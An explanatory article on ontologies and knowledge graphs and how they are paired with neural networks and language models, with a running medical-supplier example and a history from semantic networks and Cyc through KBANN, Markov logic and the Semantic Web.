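# Ontologies and knowledge graphs alongside neural networks: why they are being revisited

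## What ontologies, knowledge graphs and statistical learners are

In computing, an ontology is a formal statement of the kinds of things in a domain, the relations that can hold among them, and the rules that govern both. A knowledge graph is a set of individual facts about identified things, stored as a network so that a program can follow the links between them. Both consist of explicit symbols, so anyone with access can find, read and change a particular fact or rule. A statistical learner, of which the neural network is now the most prominent kind, has no separate entry for each fact or rule. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the learner's outputs fit a body of examples, and what it learns is spread across those numbers.

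For decades engineers built symbolic systems, such as the Semantic Web and Google's Knowledge Graph, largely by hand. Large language models, which are neural networks trained on text to predict and generate it, then seemed to make much of that work pointless. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have been pairing the two kinds of system again. The benefits they hope for are hard to judge without knowing fairly precisely what each kind contains and what a machine can do with it.

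### Two clinics and a valve

Suppose that a supplier of medical equipment has recorded five facts:

```
(Clinic A, bought, Pump X)
(Pump X, contains, Valve V)
(Valve V, made at, Plant R)
(Plant R, located in, Rotterdam)
(Clinic B, bought, Pump Y)
```

Each line is a triple, which is one fact written as subject, relation, object. If each thing is drawn as a point and each relation as an arrow, the five triples form a small knowledge graph. Pump X appears in two triples but is a single point in the graph, so a program can step from Clinic A to Pump X, Valve V, Plant R and then Rotterdam. No single triple mentions both Clinic A and Rotterdam, and they are connected only because the triples share identified things. Each thing therefore needs its own identifier. There is a Rotterdam in the Netherlands and another in New York State, and a graph that used only the name for both would join unrelated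 facts.

Researchers do not agree on what else a knowledge graph must have. Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graphs*, acknowledge that the definition "remains contentious" and adopt a broad one: any graph of data intended to gather and pass on knowledge about the real world, with entities as its nodes and relations as its edges. Tzitzikas, Ntarmos and colleagues (2026) give a stricter definition in *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management*, the joint statement of a summit held in Crete in November 2026 with support from Huawei. They define a knowledge graph as a set of facts G ⊆ I × R × I, where I is the set of individuals and R the set of relations, and require that G not contradict its ontology. Many knowledge graphs in use would not meet this requirement, or have no ontology to check against.

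### From facts to rules

The usual starting point for defining "ontology" is a sentence by the Stanford computer scientist Tom Gruber in *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications* (1993): "An ontology is an explicit specification of a conceptualization." By a conceptualization he meant the objects and concepts that somebody presumes to exist in an area of interest, along with the relationships among them. He took the word "ontology" from philosophy, where it means the study of what exists, and held that for a program, what exists is whatever the program can represent. He wanted separately built programs to be able to exchange knowledge, which requires them to use the same terms in the same way. Programs that share an ontology will use its terms consistently, but none of them need be able to answer any particular question, and Gruber described the usefulness of shared ontologies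 as a hypothesis.

Tzitzikas and colleagues put the idea in a compact form, O = (C, R, A), where C is a set of classes, R a set of relations and A a set of axioms. For the supplier, C might hold Clinic, Device, Pump, Part, Plant and City, and R the relations bought, contains, made at and located in. An axiom is a rule about classes and relations in general, as opposed to a fact about one thing. Four common kinds are enough to show how axioms work:

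| Kind of axiom | In the example | In logic |
|---|---|---|
| Subclass | Every pump is a device | Pump(x) → Device(x) |
| Domain | Whatever bought something is a clinic | bought(x, y) → Clinic(x) |
| Range | Whatever something contains is a part | contains(x, y) → Part(y) |
| Disjointness | No clinic is a part | ¬(Clinic(x) ∧ Part(x)) |

None of the five triples gives a class for Valve V, but a reasoner, a program that applies axioms to facts, can infer one. The graph holds the triple (Pump X, contains, Valve V). The range axiom applies to every x and y linked by "contains", so the reasoner substitutes Pump X for x and Valve V for y and derives Part(Valve V). It can add this to the graph as the triple (Valve V, type, Part). It can then use the disjointness axiom to conclude that Valve V is not a clinic.

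This is called entailment. *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), a specification from the web's standards body, W3C, defines one graph as entailing another if "every possible arrangement of the world" that makes the first true also makes the second true. The reasoner treats the name "Pump X" as an arbitrary label, so it can't use the subclass axiom to infer anything about Pump X until somebody adds (Pump X, type, Pump). It then follows that Pump X is a device.

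Domain and range axioms add conclusions to a graph instead of filtering its entries, which can surprise people. If a clerk mistakenly enters (Valve V, bought, Pump Y), the reasoner accepts the entry and uses the domain axiom to conclude that Valve V is a clinic. This is a contradiction only because the disjointness axiom prevents Valve V from being both a clinic and a part. The graph is then inconsistent, which W3C defines as there being no arrangement of the world that could make it true. The contradiction does not show which statement is wrong, and an error that breaks no axiom goes unnoticed. If the clerk had entered the wrong plant as the place where Valve V is made, the graph would be consistent but false. Tzitzikas and colleagues make the general point that logical consistency does not establish factual correctness. This limits any scheme for checking a language model's outputs against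 axioms.

An ontology also specifies details that may seem obvious, such as whether Pump X is one machine with a serial number or a model that hundreds of clinics might own. In this example, the pumps and valves are product models. Hogan and colleagues discuss a similar question, whether one "event" can have two venues, and conclude that such answers are conventions, useful to the extent that people agree on them and apply them consistently.

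### When a fact is missing

Nobody has recorded what is inside Pump Y. Suppose Plant R discovers a fault in Valve V, and somebody asks whether Clinic B has a pump that contains that valve.

A closed-world reading treats the graph as a complete description, so any fact it lacks is false. If the graph doesn't state that Pump Y contains Valve V, then the pump doesn't contain it, and Clinic B has no cause for concern. An open-world reading of the same data treats an unstated fact as unknown, so someone would need to inspect the pump. The two readings also respond differently to new data. If the supplier later adds (Pump Y, contains, Valve V), the closed-world answer changes from "no" to "yes", whereas an open-world reasoner has nothing to withdraw because it never concluded that the valve was absent.

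Hogan and colleagues note that many classical databases take the closed-world view, and that the open-world view suits large graphs assembled from incomplete sources. They also describe a compromise, the local closed-world assumption, which treats chosen parts of a graph as complete. The supplier might declare that its parts lists are complete for pumps it assembles itself and leave everything else open.

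Many databases also assume that different names refer to different things, but OWL, the ontology language described below, does not. Unless someone states that Pump X and Pump Y are different, an OWL reasoner must allow that they could be the same model under two names, in which case Clinic B would have the faulty valve after all.

### The standards and what they are for

RDF, the Resource Description Framework, is W3C's data model for triples. It recommends web-style global identifiers for things and relations, so that two organisations can merge their graphs without confusing two places called Rotterdam. Version 1.2, which became a Candidate Recommendation in April 2026, allows a triple to be the object of another triple. The supplier could therefore record that a catalogue lists Valve V as made at Plant R without asserting this itself.

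OWL, the Web Ontology Language, is for writing axioms. RDF Schema, a simpler companion, covers subclass, domain and range, but disjointness and many richer rules, such as property chains, need OWL. If the supplier declares a property chain in which "contains" followed by "made at" implies "depends on", a reasoner can derive (Pump X, depends on, Plant R). With the full range of features that Hogan and colleagues list, whether one graph entails another is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always halt with the right answer. Practical reasoners therefore either restrict which axioms a modeller may write or miss some conclusions. Hogan and colleagues suggest restriction for fields such as medicine, where a missed conclusion may do harm.

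SPARQL is the query language for RDF. Dublin Core, an organisation concerned with metadata standards, compares its role to that of SQL for ordinary databases and dates its first standard version to January 2008. A query is a pattern of triples with variables in it. To find clinics that own a device with a part from Rotterdam, one would ask (in simplified notation) for every match of

```
?clinic  bought      ?device
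?device  contains    ?part
?part    made at     ?plant
?plant   located in  Rotterdam
```

The query processor looks for values that turn all four lines into triples in the graph. Here it finds one set, in which the clinic is Clinic A. Clinic B is absent, but the result table alone doesn't show whether that means "no" or "not known", which is the open-world question again. A query for everything of type Part would find nothing in the original five triples, because Valve V's type is entailed but not stated. An engineer can have the reasoner add all such conclusions to the graph beforehand, or have software rewrite the query so that it also looks for anything that "contains" points to.

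SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, is mainly for checking data. Take the rule that every pump has at least one part, and suppose the graph identifies Pump Y as a pump but lists no parts for it. If the rule is written as an OWL axiom, a reasoner concludes that Pump Y has some unnamed part. If it is written in SHACL, a validator reports the missing part as an error. SHACL is therefore better suited than OWL to detecting missing data, though W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026), an August working draft, also lists inference among SHACL's uses.

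Property graphs are the main alternative to RDF, and popular graph databases such as Neo4j use them. Their nodes and arrows can hold labels and values directly, so the "bought" arrow from Clinic A to Pump X could include a date and a price. In plain triples, the purchase would need its own node, with the date and price attached to it. Hogan and colleagues report that data can be converted between the two models without loss, and that the choice often depends on which software is available.

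### Taxonomies, schemas and semantic layers

Several neighbouring terms get mixed up with ontology, sometimes by people with something to sell.

A taxonomy only arranges classes in a hierarchy. With the taxonomy alone, a program could infer that a pump is a device, but not that Valve V is a part, because that requires an axiom about the relation "contains". There is no sharp line between taxonomies and ontologies, however. Critics complained that Gruber's definition of an ontology covered everything from glossaries to full logical theories. In *Ontology*, Gruber (2009) accepted this breadth and argued that something is an ontology because of how it is used. *A Knowledge Engineering Primer* (2023) observes that the ontology in a typical knowledge graph is shallow or only a small part of the graph, which consists mostly of instances.

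A database schema specifies the form data must take to be stored. Uschold, who has compared schemas and ontologies feature by feature, describes a schema as focused on data and an ontology as focused on meaning, though he finds most of his twenty-five features relevant to both. If a schema requires every contained item to be in a table of parts already, the database will reject the record about Valve V until someone registers the valve. An ontology's range axiom allows the record, and together they imply that the valve is a part. Schemas are also generally written before data is added, while the builders of a graph can begin with facts and add structure as they learn what they have.

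"Semantic layer" is a business term with a narrow and a wide sense. In the narrow sense, which IBM uses, a semantic layer maps technical items in a company's databases to familiar business terms and fixes the formulas for standard metrics, so an analyst can ask for "quarterly revenue" without writing SQL. Wixom and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for a Semantic Layer*, use the wide sense, which covers all the technologies and techniques that give an organisation one consistent description of its data, including taxonomies and ontologies. In their main case, Healthcare IQ, a company that analyses hospital purchasing, found that one hospital recorded a "Sterile Gauze Pad, 4x4" while another entered the code "SG-44-STR". The company used ontologies and business rules to match such entries to standard products, and trained language-processing models on custom dictionaries to classify product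 descriptions scraped from the web. A company that says it has a semantic layer may therefore have formal axioms or a list of agreed metric definitions.

### What a statistical learner holds instead

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. It turns an input into a list of numbers, multiplies these by its weights and sums the results through many layers, and produces an output. During training, a procedure compares the output with the desired one, computes how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. After enough repetitions, the function often does well on inputs that were not in its training data.

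A trained neural network contains no stored statement, such as "whatever something contains is a part", that someone could read, correct or delete. The network may behave as though it followed that rule, and researchers can sometimes trace parts of the mechanism. A fact typically depends on many weights, each of which contributes to many other facts, so a change made to fix one answer may disturb others.

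A neural network can also express degrees of confidence. A network trained on the parts lists of many pumps might give a probability of 0.8 (an invented figure) that Pump Y contains Valve V, because similar pumps do. A closed-world reading gives "no" here and an open-world reading gives "unknown", and 0.8 is more useful than either to someone deciding which clinic to telephone first. The drawback is that the network would also give a probability, perhaps 0.97, for Pump X, even though that answer is on record.

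A language model is a network of this kind that predicts text. Given the preceding words or word fragments w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, it computes a probability for every possible next one, P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁). The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. To predict well across a huge body of text, the model must absorb much of what the text is about. This content is usually called parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters. It comes from the training text, so it won't include a purchase that Clinic A made last week or one that appears only in private records.

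An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, a passage or an entity. Training arranges embeddings so that similar items lie close together. A common measure of closeness for two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which approaches 1 as their directions align. "Infusion device" and "pump" can have close embeddings although they share no word, which is useful in search. But closeness doesn't show how two things are related. Pump X and Pump Y may be close simply because both are pumps, and their embeddings don't reliably show whether only one of them contains the valve.

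Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, supplies a model with material it did not store in training. Software fetches passages relevant to the user's question, often those whose embeddings are closest to the question's, and places them in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. The material can be updated without retraining the model, and the user can check the answer against it. The software can also fetch triples from a graph instead of text.

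### What "complement" means here

People who want to combine the two kinds of system say that each does well what the other does badly. The graph gives exact answers that someone can trace to particular triples and correct by editing them. But it cannot answer a question phrased in words its builders did not anticipate, it has gaps wherever nobody entered the data, and it costs money to build. A language model handles odd phrasing easily and makes reasonable guesses about gaps. According to Tzitzikas and colleagues, however, a model running as an agent misremembers, hallucinates (produces fluent falsehoods), uses long inputs unevenly, and may answer the same question differently when the wording changes. They think language models can help by drafting ontologies and completing graphs, and ontologies can help by guiding and validating what the models produce. Many of the signatories have spent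 their careers on knowledge representation or data management, so their confidence in structured knowledge is to be expected.

The claim holds only while language models remain bad at the things graphs do well, and the models keep changing. If a model with an ordinary search tool can reliably work out from the clinics' purchase records and the supplier's parts lists who is exposed to a fault in Rotterdam, then for that purpose the graph is a second copy of the data that somebody has to maintain.

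## How symbolic knowledge and neural networks were combined before large language models

The knowledge graph descends from a model of human memory. In the 1960s Ross Quillian, then a doctoral student at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, proposed that people store concepts as points with labelled links between them, such as "is a" and "has". His semantic network stored each fact once, at the most general level where it held. "Has skin" was stored at "animal", so to decide whether a canary has skin, a program had to follow the links from "canary" to "bird" to "animal". In 1969 Quillian and the psychologist Allan Collins timed people answering such questions and found that they were slower to confirm that a canary has skin than that a canary can sing. Later experiments found exceptions to this pattern (people confirm that a dog is an animal faster than that it is a mammal), but the idea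 of inheriting facts from general classes remained in use, and ontologies now express it through subclass axioms.

In 1974 Marvin Minsky of MIT introduced frames, which organize knowledge into larger units. A frame describes a typical situation, such as a child's birthday party, with slots for the guests, presents and food, and a default value for each slot. A program that reads about a party can assume that there was a cake until it reads otherwise. Defaults suit everyday knowledge, which has many exceptions, but ordinary logic does not allow a later fact to overturn a conclusion. In 1975 the computer scientist William Woods pointed out that links in semantic networks were ambiguous. A link from "telephone" to "black" could mean that telephones are black or just represent the idea of a black telephone, and researchers seldom specified which they meant. Attempts to define such links precisely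 led to the description logics of the 1980s, which OWL is based on.

Expert systems were the first of these ideas to make money. They stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules, which an inference program chained together. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. In 1979 outside specialists reviewed prescriptions for ten meningitis cases without knowing who had written them, and accepted MYCIN's at least as often as those of Stanford faculty. No hospital used MYCIN routinely. XCON, at Digital Equipment Corporation, checked and completed customers' computer orders, and the company said it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. By the late 1980s XCON had about 10,000 rules, and engineers had to rewrite a large share of them every year as the products changed.

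Edward Feigenbaum, one of the founders of the field, called getting rules out of experts a bottleneck, because experts can often do things that they cannot state precisely enough for a machine. The rules also failed badly outside their own subject. Douglas Lenat often told a story about a program for diagnosing skin disease that was given a description of his rusty car and diagnosed measles. Maintaining the systems cost companies more than they had planned, the market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987, and investors put their money elsewhere.

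### Cyc

Lenat set out to write down the common sense that expert systems lacked. He began Cyc in July 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium that American companies had set up in response to Japan's "fifth-generation" computer project. Cyc was meant to contain facts too obvious to appear in encyclopedias, such as the fact that people stop buying things once they die. Lenat expected that after some years of manual entry, Cyc would contain enough knowledge to learn the rest from text.

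Cyc's language, CycL, can express much more than triples. For example, one axiom states that every chordate (the group that includes vertebrates) has a female animal as its mother, so Cyc can infer that a mother exists without having a name for her. Common-sense statements can also contradict each other across settings, as vampires exist in *Dracula* but not in reality. Cyc's builders therefore divided the knowledge base into "microtheories", each of which had to be internally consistent, though the knowledge base as a whole did not.

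Gaps kept appearing in Cyc's knowledge. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville describe a well-known case in their textbook *Deep Learning* (2016). Cyc was processing a story about a man named Fred who shaved with an electric razor. It had a rule that people have no electrical parts, but it inferred that Fred had some while he was shaving, so it generated a question about whether he was still a person during that time. Nobody had entered the fact that holding an object does not make it part of your body.

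Cyc had about 100,000 terms and a million axioms by 1994, and about 1.5 million terms and 24.5 million axioms by 2017, most of them written by hand. By 2002 the project had taken $60 million and 600 person-years of work. The Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to let researchers query its heart surgery records, and the search company Lycos used it for a time to distinguish between meanings of search terms. A free version, OpenCyc, reached 239,000 concepts and about two million facts, mostly statements that one class belongs to another, before Cyc's developer withdrew it in 2017.

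The machine learning researcher Pedro Domingos called Cyc a "catastrophic failure" in a 2015 book, because it needed endless data and could not develop on its own. That is fair when Cyc is judged against Lenat's original plan, since it never reached the stage of learning mainly by reading. It did better as a business, and in 2014 Lenat reported that the company had no debts or outside investors. Outsiders have had little chance to test how well Cyc reasons, because the inference engine is proprietary.

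### The dispute over systematic thought

Neural networks returned to fashion in the mid-1980s, when backpropagation made it practical to train networks with several layers. Their supporters, the connectionists, proposed them as a theory of the mind as well as an engineering tool. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Someone who learned English from a phrase book might know how to say the first but not the second, but real speakers can say both. The natural explanation is that the two thoughts contain the same parts in different positions, and Fodor and Pylyshyn held that connectionist representations had no parts to rearrange.

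Fodor and Pylyshyn showed that adding roles to a network's features is not enough to record who did what to whom. Suppose that a network represents "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" by switching on six features: John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient. "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" switches on the same six. The designer could add a feature for being the one who loves Mary, but continuing this way would require about as many features as there are sentences. Two triples, (John, loves, Mary) and (Bill, hates, Sally), avoid the problem because each records its own subject and object. Fodor and Pylyshyn also warned against reading a diagram of a neural network as if it were a diagram of symbolic relations. An arrow in a neural network diagram means that one unit sends activation to another, and it cannot mean "loves".

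They accepted that a network could manipulate symbols, since a network can implement any computer. But they argued that the symbols would then explain the thinking, and the network would be a hardware detail.

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, took the opposite view of which level matters. The numbers in a network stand for fine-grained features below the concepts that people consciously use, and a description in terms of symbols is only approximate. Two years later Smolensky worked out how a pattern of numbers could carry structure too. Give John the vector (1, 2), the girl (3, 1), the role of lover (1, 0) and the role of loved one (0, 1). Multiply each number in a person's vector by each number in that person's role to get a small grid, and add the two grids:

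```
John loves the girl       The girl loves John
      1  3                       3  1
      2  1                       1  2
```

The two thoughts now contain the same ingredients but have different patterns. Multiplying either grid by the vector for the lover role recovers the lover, which is (1, 2) for the left grid and (3, 1) for the right. With roles this simple, the answer is just the first column, but the method also works when each role is spread across many numbers and no single number represents only John.

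Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that this showed only that a network could be systematic, when the task was to explain why minds always are. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed to several earlier attempts to build structured representations in networks, and concluded that structure could not be the main point in dispute. According to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), quite a number of models had been proposed in answer to the challenge, but it was generally unclear whether they met it. Today's language models easily handle both sentences about John, so the example no longer demonstrates a practical limit of networks, though what it shows about minds is a separate question.

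Engineers could learn from the dispute between symbolic and connectionist researchers without settling it. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990, reprinted in *AI Magazine* in 1991), Minsky criticised both camps. He thought the symbolic researchers had worried about consistency and proof too early, and their programs could not handle exceptions or use approximate knowledge. In his view, this was why robots could assemble intricate machinery in a factory, where conditions are constrained, but could not help with housework. The connectionists wanted learning machines with as little built-in structure as possible, and their networks could recognise patterns but could not search through alternatives or hold several things in short-term memory. Minsky thought both camps were imitating physics, which has a few simple laws, although the brain evolved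 and has a great many specialised parts.

He wanted systems that kept several representations of the same thing and switched to another when one failed. He thought ontologies were inadequate for finding relevant knowledge because they sort things by their features and ignore what someone wants to do with them. For example, two armchairs of the same shape are alike to someone who wants to sit down but very different to someone who has to carry them upstairs.

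### A rule turned into a neural unit

Some researchers were already building the sort of hybrid Minsky had in mind. One such system, KBANN, converts a set of roughly correct rules into a neural network and then trains the network on examples. Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik applied it to genetics in *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences* (1990), and Towell and Shavlik described it in full in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (1994).

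The medical supplier in the earlier example might have a rule that a pump is at risk if it contains Valve V and is in use. KBANN creates one unit for "at risk" with an incoming link for each condition. It gives each link the same weight ω, usually 4, and gives the unit a bias of (P − ½)ω, where P is the number of conditions that must be true. Here P is 2, so the bias is 1.5 × 4 = 6. The unit adds up its weighted inputs, subtracts the bias and passes the result z through the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

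| Contains Valve V | In use | Weighted sum | Sum minus bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.002 |

If outputs above 0.5 count as "true", the unit computes the rule. A condition that must be false gets a weight of −4 and does not count towards P. When any one of several conditions is enough, the bias drops to ω/2, so a single true input gives a sum of 4 − 2 = 2 and an output of 0.88 again. If a rule's conditions are the conclusions of other rules, its unit takes its inputs from those rules' units. The signal weakens slightly along the way, so two inputs of 0.88 produce an output of only 0.74. A larger ω would keep the outputs closer to 0 and 1, but units that close to their limits respond less to small changes in their weights.

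Logicians had known since the 1940s that networks of simple units could compute logical rules. Towell and Shavlik went on to train such a network. Before training, KBANN adds inputs that the rules omit but an expert thinks may matter, along with links of almost zero weight between neighbouring layers. The network therefore starts out as a copy of the rules but can depart from them as it learns. Backpropagation then adjusts every weight and bias to fit the examples. If pumps in storage are just as risky, the weight on "in use" can shrink and the bias can fall until the valve alone is enough. If the risk depends on something the rule's author never considered, a link that began near zero can grow.

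The network's initial outputs were close to 0 or 1, which made errors hard to correct. Under the usual measure of error, the correction to an output a contains the factor a(1 − a), which is about 0.002 when a is 0.002. Training therefore barely changes such an output, even when it is wrong. Towell and Shavlik instead used cross-entropy, an error measure in which this factor cancels out.

Their first test was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that come before genes in bacteria, from sequences of 57 letters. Noordewier took the rules from the biological literature. On their own, the rules were useless as a classifier because they rejected all 106 examples, half of which were promoters. Yet the network that started from them made fewer errors on unseen sequences than six methods that learned only from examples and two methods that biologists had proposed. With small training sets,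 its error rate was about 20 percentage points below that of an ordinary network. It needed about 15 examples to come within five percentage points of the error rate it reached with 80, while the ordinary network needed more than 50 to come close to its own best.

That lead shrank as the examples accumulated, to about four points with the full promoter set. The second test concerned splice junctions, the places where a cell cuts superfluous material out of a gene's sequence. It had 3,190 examples and a much sparser set of rules. With the largest training sets, KBANN did two points worse than the ordinary network. Towell and Shavlik thought the sparse rules might be the cause, or that starting from any theory might keep a network from finding a very different and better solution. The rules helped most when training data was scarce.

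They also damaged the promoter rules on purpose. Adding irrelevant conditions did little harm, even when there was one for every two genuine conditions. Reversing conditions, so that a rule required the opposite of what it should, eliminated the advantage once about 30% of them were reversed. Another experiment kept the network's layout but used random starting weights. This network did no better than an ordinary one, so the layout alone did not explain the advantage.

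Training blurs the match between units and rules, so a user who wants rules back has to extract them. Towell and Shavlik did this for the same kind of network in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991) and obtained rules nearly as accurate as the network. A more basic limit was that KBANN's rules could not contain variables. "Whatever something contains is part of it" is one axiom in an ontology, but KBANN would need a separate rule for every pair of things. Interest in these hybrids, and in neural networks generally, declined in the later 1990s as researchers moved to statistical methods that were easier to train and analyse. When neural networks became popular again around 2012, they had millions of examples to learn from, and the advantage KBANN gained from its initial rules had disappeared when examples were plentiful.

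### Rules with weights

Another line of work kept logical variables but did not use a neural network. In pure logic, one false rule can make a knowledge base useless by introducing a contradiction, from which every statement follows. Nearly every interesting rule about daily life has exceptions. Richardson and Domingos (2006), in *Markov logic networks*, therefore gave each rule a weight instead of requiring it to always hold. A possible world becomes less probable the more often it violates a rule and the higher that rule's weight.

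A world x, in this sense, is a complete list of which facts are true. Its probability is

P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σ wᵢ nᵢ(x))

where wᵢ is the weight of rule i and nᵢ(x) is the number of ways of filling in the rule's variables that make it true in x. Z is the sum of the exponential terms over all possible worlds, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Richardson and Domingos illustrate the idea with two people, Anna and Bob, and two rules. "Smoking causes cancer" has weight 1.5, and "if two people are friends, either both smoke or neither does" has weight 1.1. Suppose we know that Anna smokes and that she and Bob are each other's friends. That leaves four possible worlds, which differ in whether Bob smokes and whether he has cancer. The friendship rule applies once to Anna and Bob and once to Bob and Anna, so it adds 2 × 1.1 = 2.2 if Bob smokes and nothing if he doesn't. The cancer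 rule adds 1.5 unless Bob smokes and has no cancer. Everything else is the same in all four worlds, so it cancels out.

| Bob smokes | Bob has cancer | Σ wᵢ nᵢ | exp | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 2.2 + 1.5 = 3.7 | 40.4 | 0.69 |
| yes | no | 2.2 | 9.0 | 0.15 |
| no | yes | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.08 |
| no | no | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.08 |

Bob therefore smokes with probability 0.85. If he does smoke, his probability of cancer is 0.69/0.85, or about 0.82, which equals 1/(1 + e^−1.5). As the weight grows, this probability approaches 1, so ordinary logic is the limiting case. If Bob doesn't smoke, the model puts his probability of cancer at 0.5, which is absurd. The rule doesn't constrain non-smokers, so the modeller has to add a separate weighted statement about how common cancer is.

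Richardson and Domingos tested Markov logic on records from their own computer science department at the University of Washington. Four volunteers wrote 96 rules, such as "each student has at most one advisor", and some of the rules conflicted. The task was to work out who advised whom from the department's other records. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system ranks true pairs above false ones. Markov logic with the volunteers' rules scored 0.215. The same rules under pure logic scored 0.059, the best purely logical system 0.084, and the better of two purely statistical systems 0.054. All of these scores are low, partly because the records were so incomplete. Adding rules that a program had found in the data lowered Markov logic's score to 0.152.

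Markov logic was limited by the amount of computation it needed. A rule about friends of friends has three variables, so for the department's 442 people it would have 442³, or about 86 million, versions. Richardson and Domingos estimated that learning the weights the standard way would take between 20 and 400 days. A shortcut based on each fact given its neighbours reduced this to 16 minutes, but working out the answers for one research group could still take 24 minutes. Markov logic also needs its input as symbols, so it could not take in a photograph or a paragraph, and from about 2012 most of the excitement in machine learning was about systems that could. Later hybrids such as DeepProbLog (2018) use neural networks to supply the symbols.

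### From the Semantic Web to Google's Knowledge Graph

Meanwhile, Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, was trying to get everyone to write the knowledge down together. In a *Scientific American* article of May 2001, he, James Hendler and Ora Lassila described software agents that arrange a course of physical therapy for somebody's mother by comparing clinics' opening hours, insurance cover and distance from home. The agents could do this if clinics published such facts in RDF and defined their terms in ontologies. W3C produced the standards over the next few years.

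Few publishers had a reason to mark up their pages in RDF. The work took effort immediately but was useful only once enough others had done it and somebody had written software agents to use the markup. The writer Cory Doctorow argued in 2001 that people are lazy about describing their own pages and will lie when it brings them visitors. Separate communities also defined overlapping terms differently, so someone still had to reconcile the ontologies. In 2009 Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, all at Google, argued that statistics over huge amounts of ordinary text could replace much of this labour.

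Graphs of plain facts were much more successful than formal axioms. DBpedia, which started in 2007, used software to turn the fact boxes in Wikipedia articles into triples. Metaweb launched Freebase, which volunteers could edit, the same year. Google bought Metaweb in 2010, and in May 2012 it announced the Knowledge Graph, with more than 500 million things and 3.5 billion facts about them, under the slogan "things, not strings". Google could now distinguish the Taj Mahal monument from the musician of the same name. Wikidata, the Wikimedia Foundation's free graph, opened later that year, and Google closed Freebase in 2016 after offering its data to Wikidata. Search engines also gave publishers a reason to add structured data to their pages, which the Semantic Web had lacked. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo introduced schema.org, a simple shared vocabulary, in 2011, and pages that used it got more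 prominent listings. Ramanathan Guha, a leader of both schema.org and the early work on RDF, had previously helped to run Cyc.

Each fact in a knowledge graph is useful on its own. A graph that lacks half of the world's bridges can still give the heights of the others, and a mistake about one bridge does not affect the rest. An axiom applies to every case, so its author has to foresee the exceptions, everyone who shares it has to agree on it, and one wrong entry can make the whole graph inconsistent. Search companies mostly needed to look things up, which takes little reasoning. Wikidata has rules about how editors should use its relations, but it treats them as prompts for a human to check, and it stores conflicting claims side by side with their sources. Researchers also found that they could train embeddings on a graph's triples to predict missing ones without any axioms.

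Biomedicine was the main exception. In 1998 scientists working on the genomes of flies, mice and yeast founded the Gene Ontology because each group was describing the same gene functions in different words. SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary for health records, has more than 350,000 concepts, many with formal definitions. If bacterial pneumonia is defined as pneumonia caused by a bacterium, a reasoner can file it under both pneumonia and bacterial infection, so editors don't have to maintain hundreds of thousands of such links by hand. SNOMED CT uses only kinds of axiom that a reasoner can process quickly. Biomedicine also has public money for shared resources, concepts that last for decades, and a strong interest in not confusing one disease with another, a combination few businesses have.

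### Kautz's classification and the "third wave"

By 2020 deep neural networks had become the main method for image recognition, translation and many other tasks. Critics increasingly complained that the networks needed enormous amounts of data, failed on cases unlike their training examples and gave no explanation for their outputs. In a lecture that February to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the computer scientist Henry Kautz grouped the ways of combining neural networks with symbols into six types.

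| Arrangement | Example |
|---|---|
| Symbols go in and symbols come out, with a network in between | A language model, which reads and writes words |
| A symbolic program is in charge and calls a network | AlphaGo, whose search through possible moves calls networks that judge Go positions |
| A network turns raw data into symbols, and a symbolic program reasons about them | The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, which answers questions about pictures |
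| A symbolic program produces the examples on which a network trains | A network that learns calculus from problems that an algebra program has solved |
| Symbolic rules determine the network's structure | Logic Tensor Networks; KBANN also fits here |
| A network contains a symbolic reasoner and uses it when needed | A long-term goal in 2020; a language model that calls a theorem prover comes close |

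The classification is convenient but very loose at one end. If a system only has to read and write words to count as a hybrid, every language model qualifies, including those whose builders deliberately put no rules in. Markov logic does not fit anywhere in the classification because it contains no neural network. The classification also does not distinguish a graph of plain facts from an ontology with axioms, so two systems in the same row may use very different kinds of knowledge.

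The movement took its slogan from *Neurosymbolic AI: The 3rd Wave*, which Artur d'Avila Garcez and Luís Lamb posted in December 2020. The first two waves were symbolic AI and deep learning, and they wanted the third to combine learning with reasoning in one principled framework. Ten months earlier, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had asked for much the same in *The Next Decade in AI*, with more emphasis on large stores of prior knowledge. He named Cyc as an ambitious attempt to build such a store.

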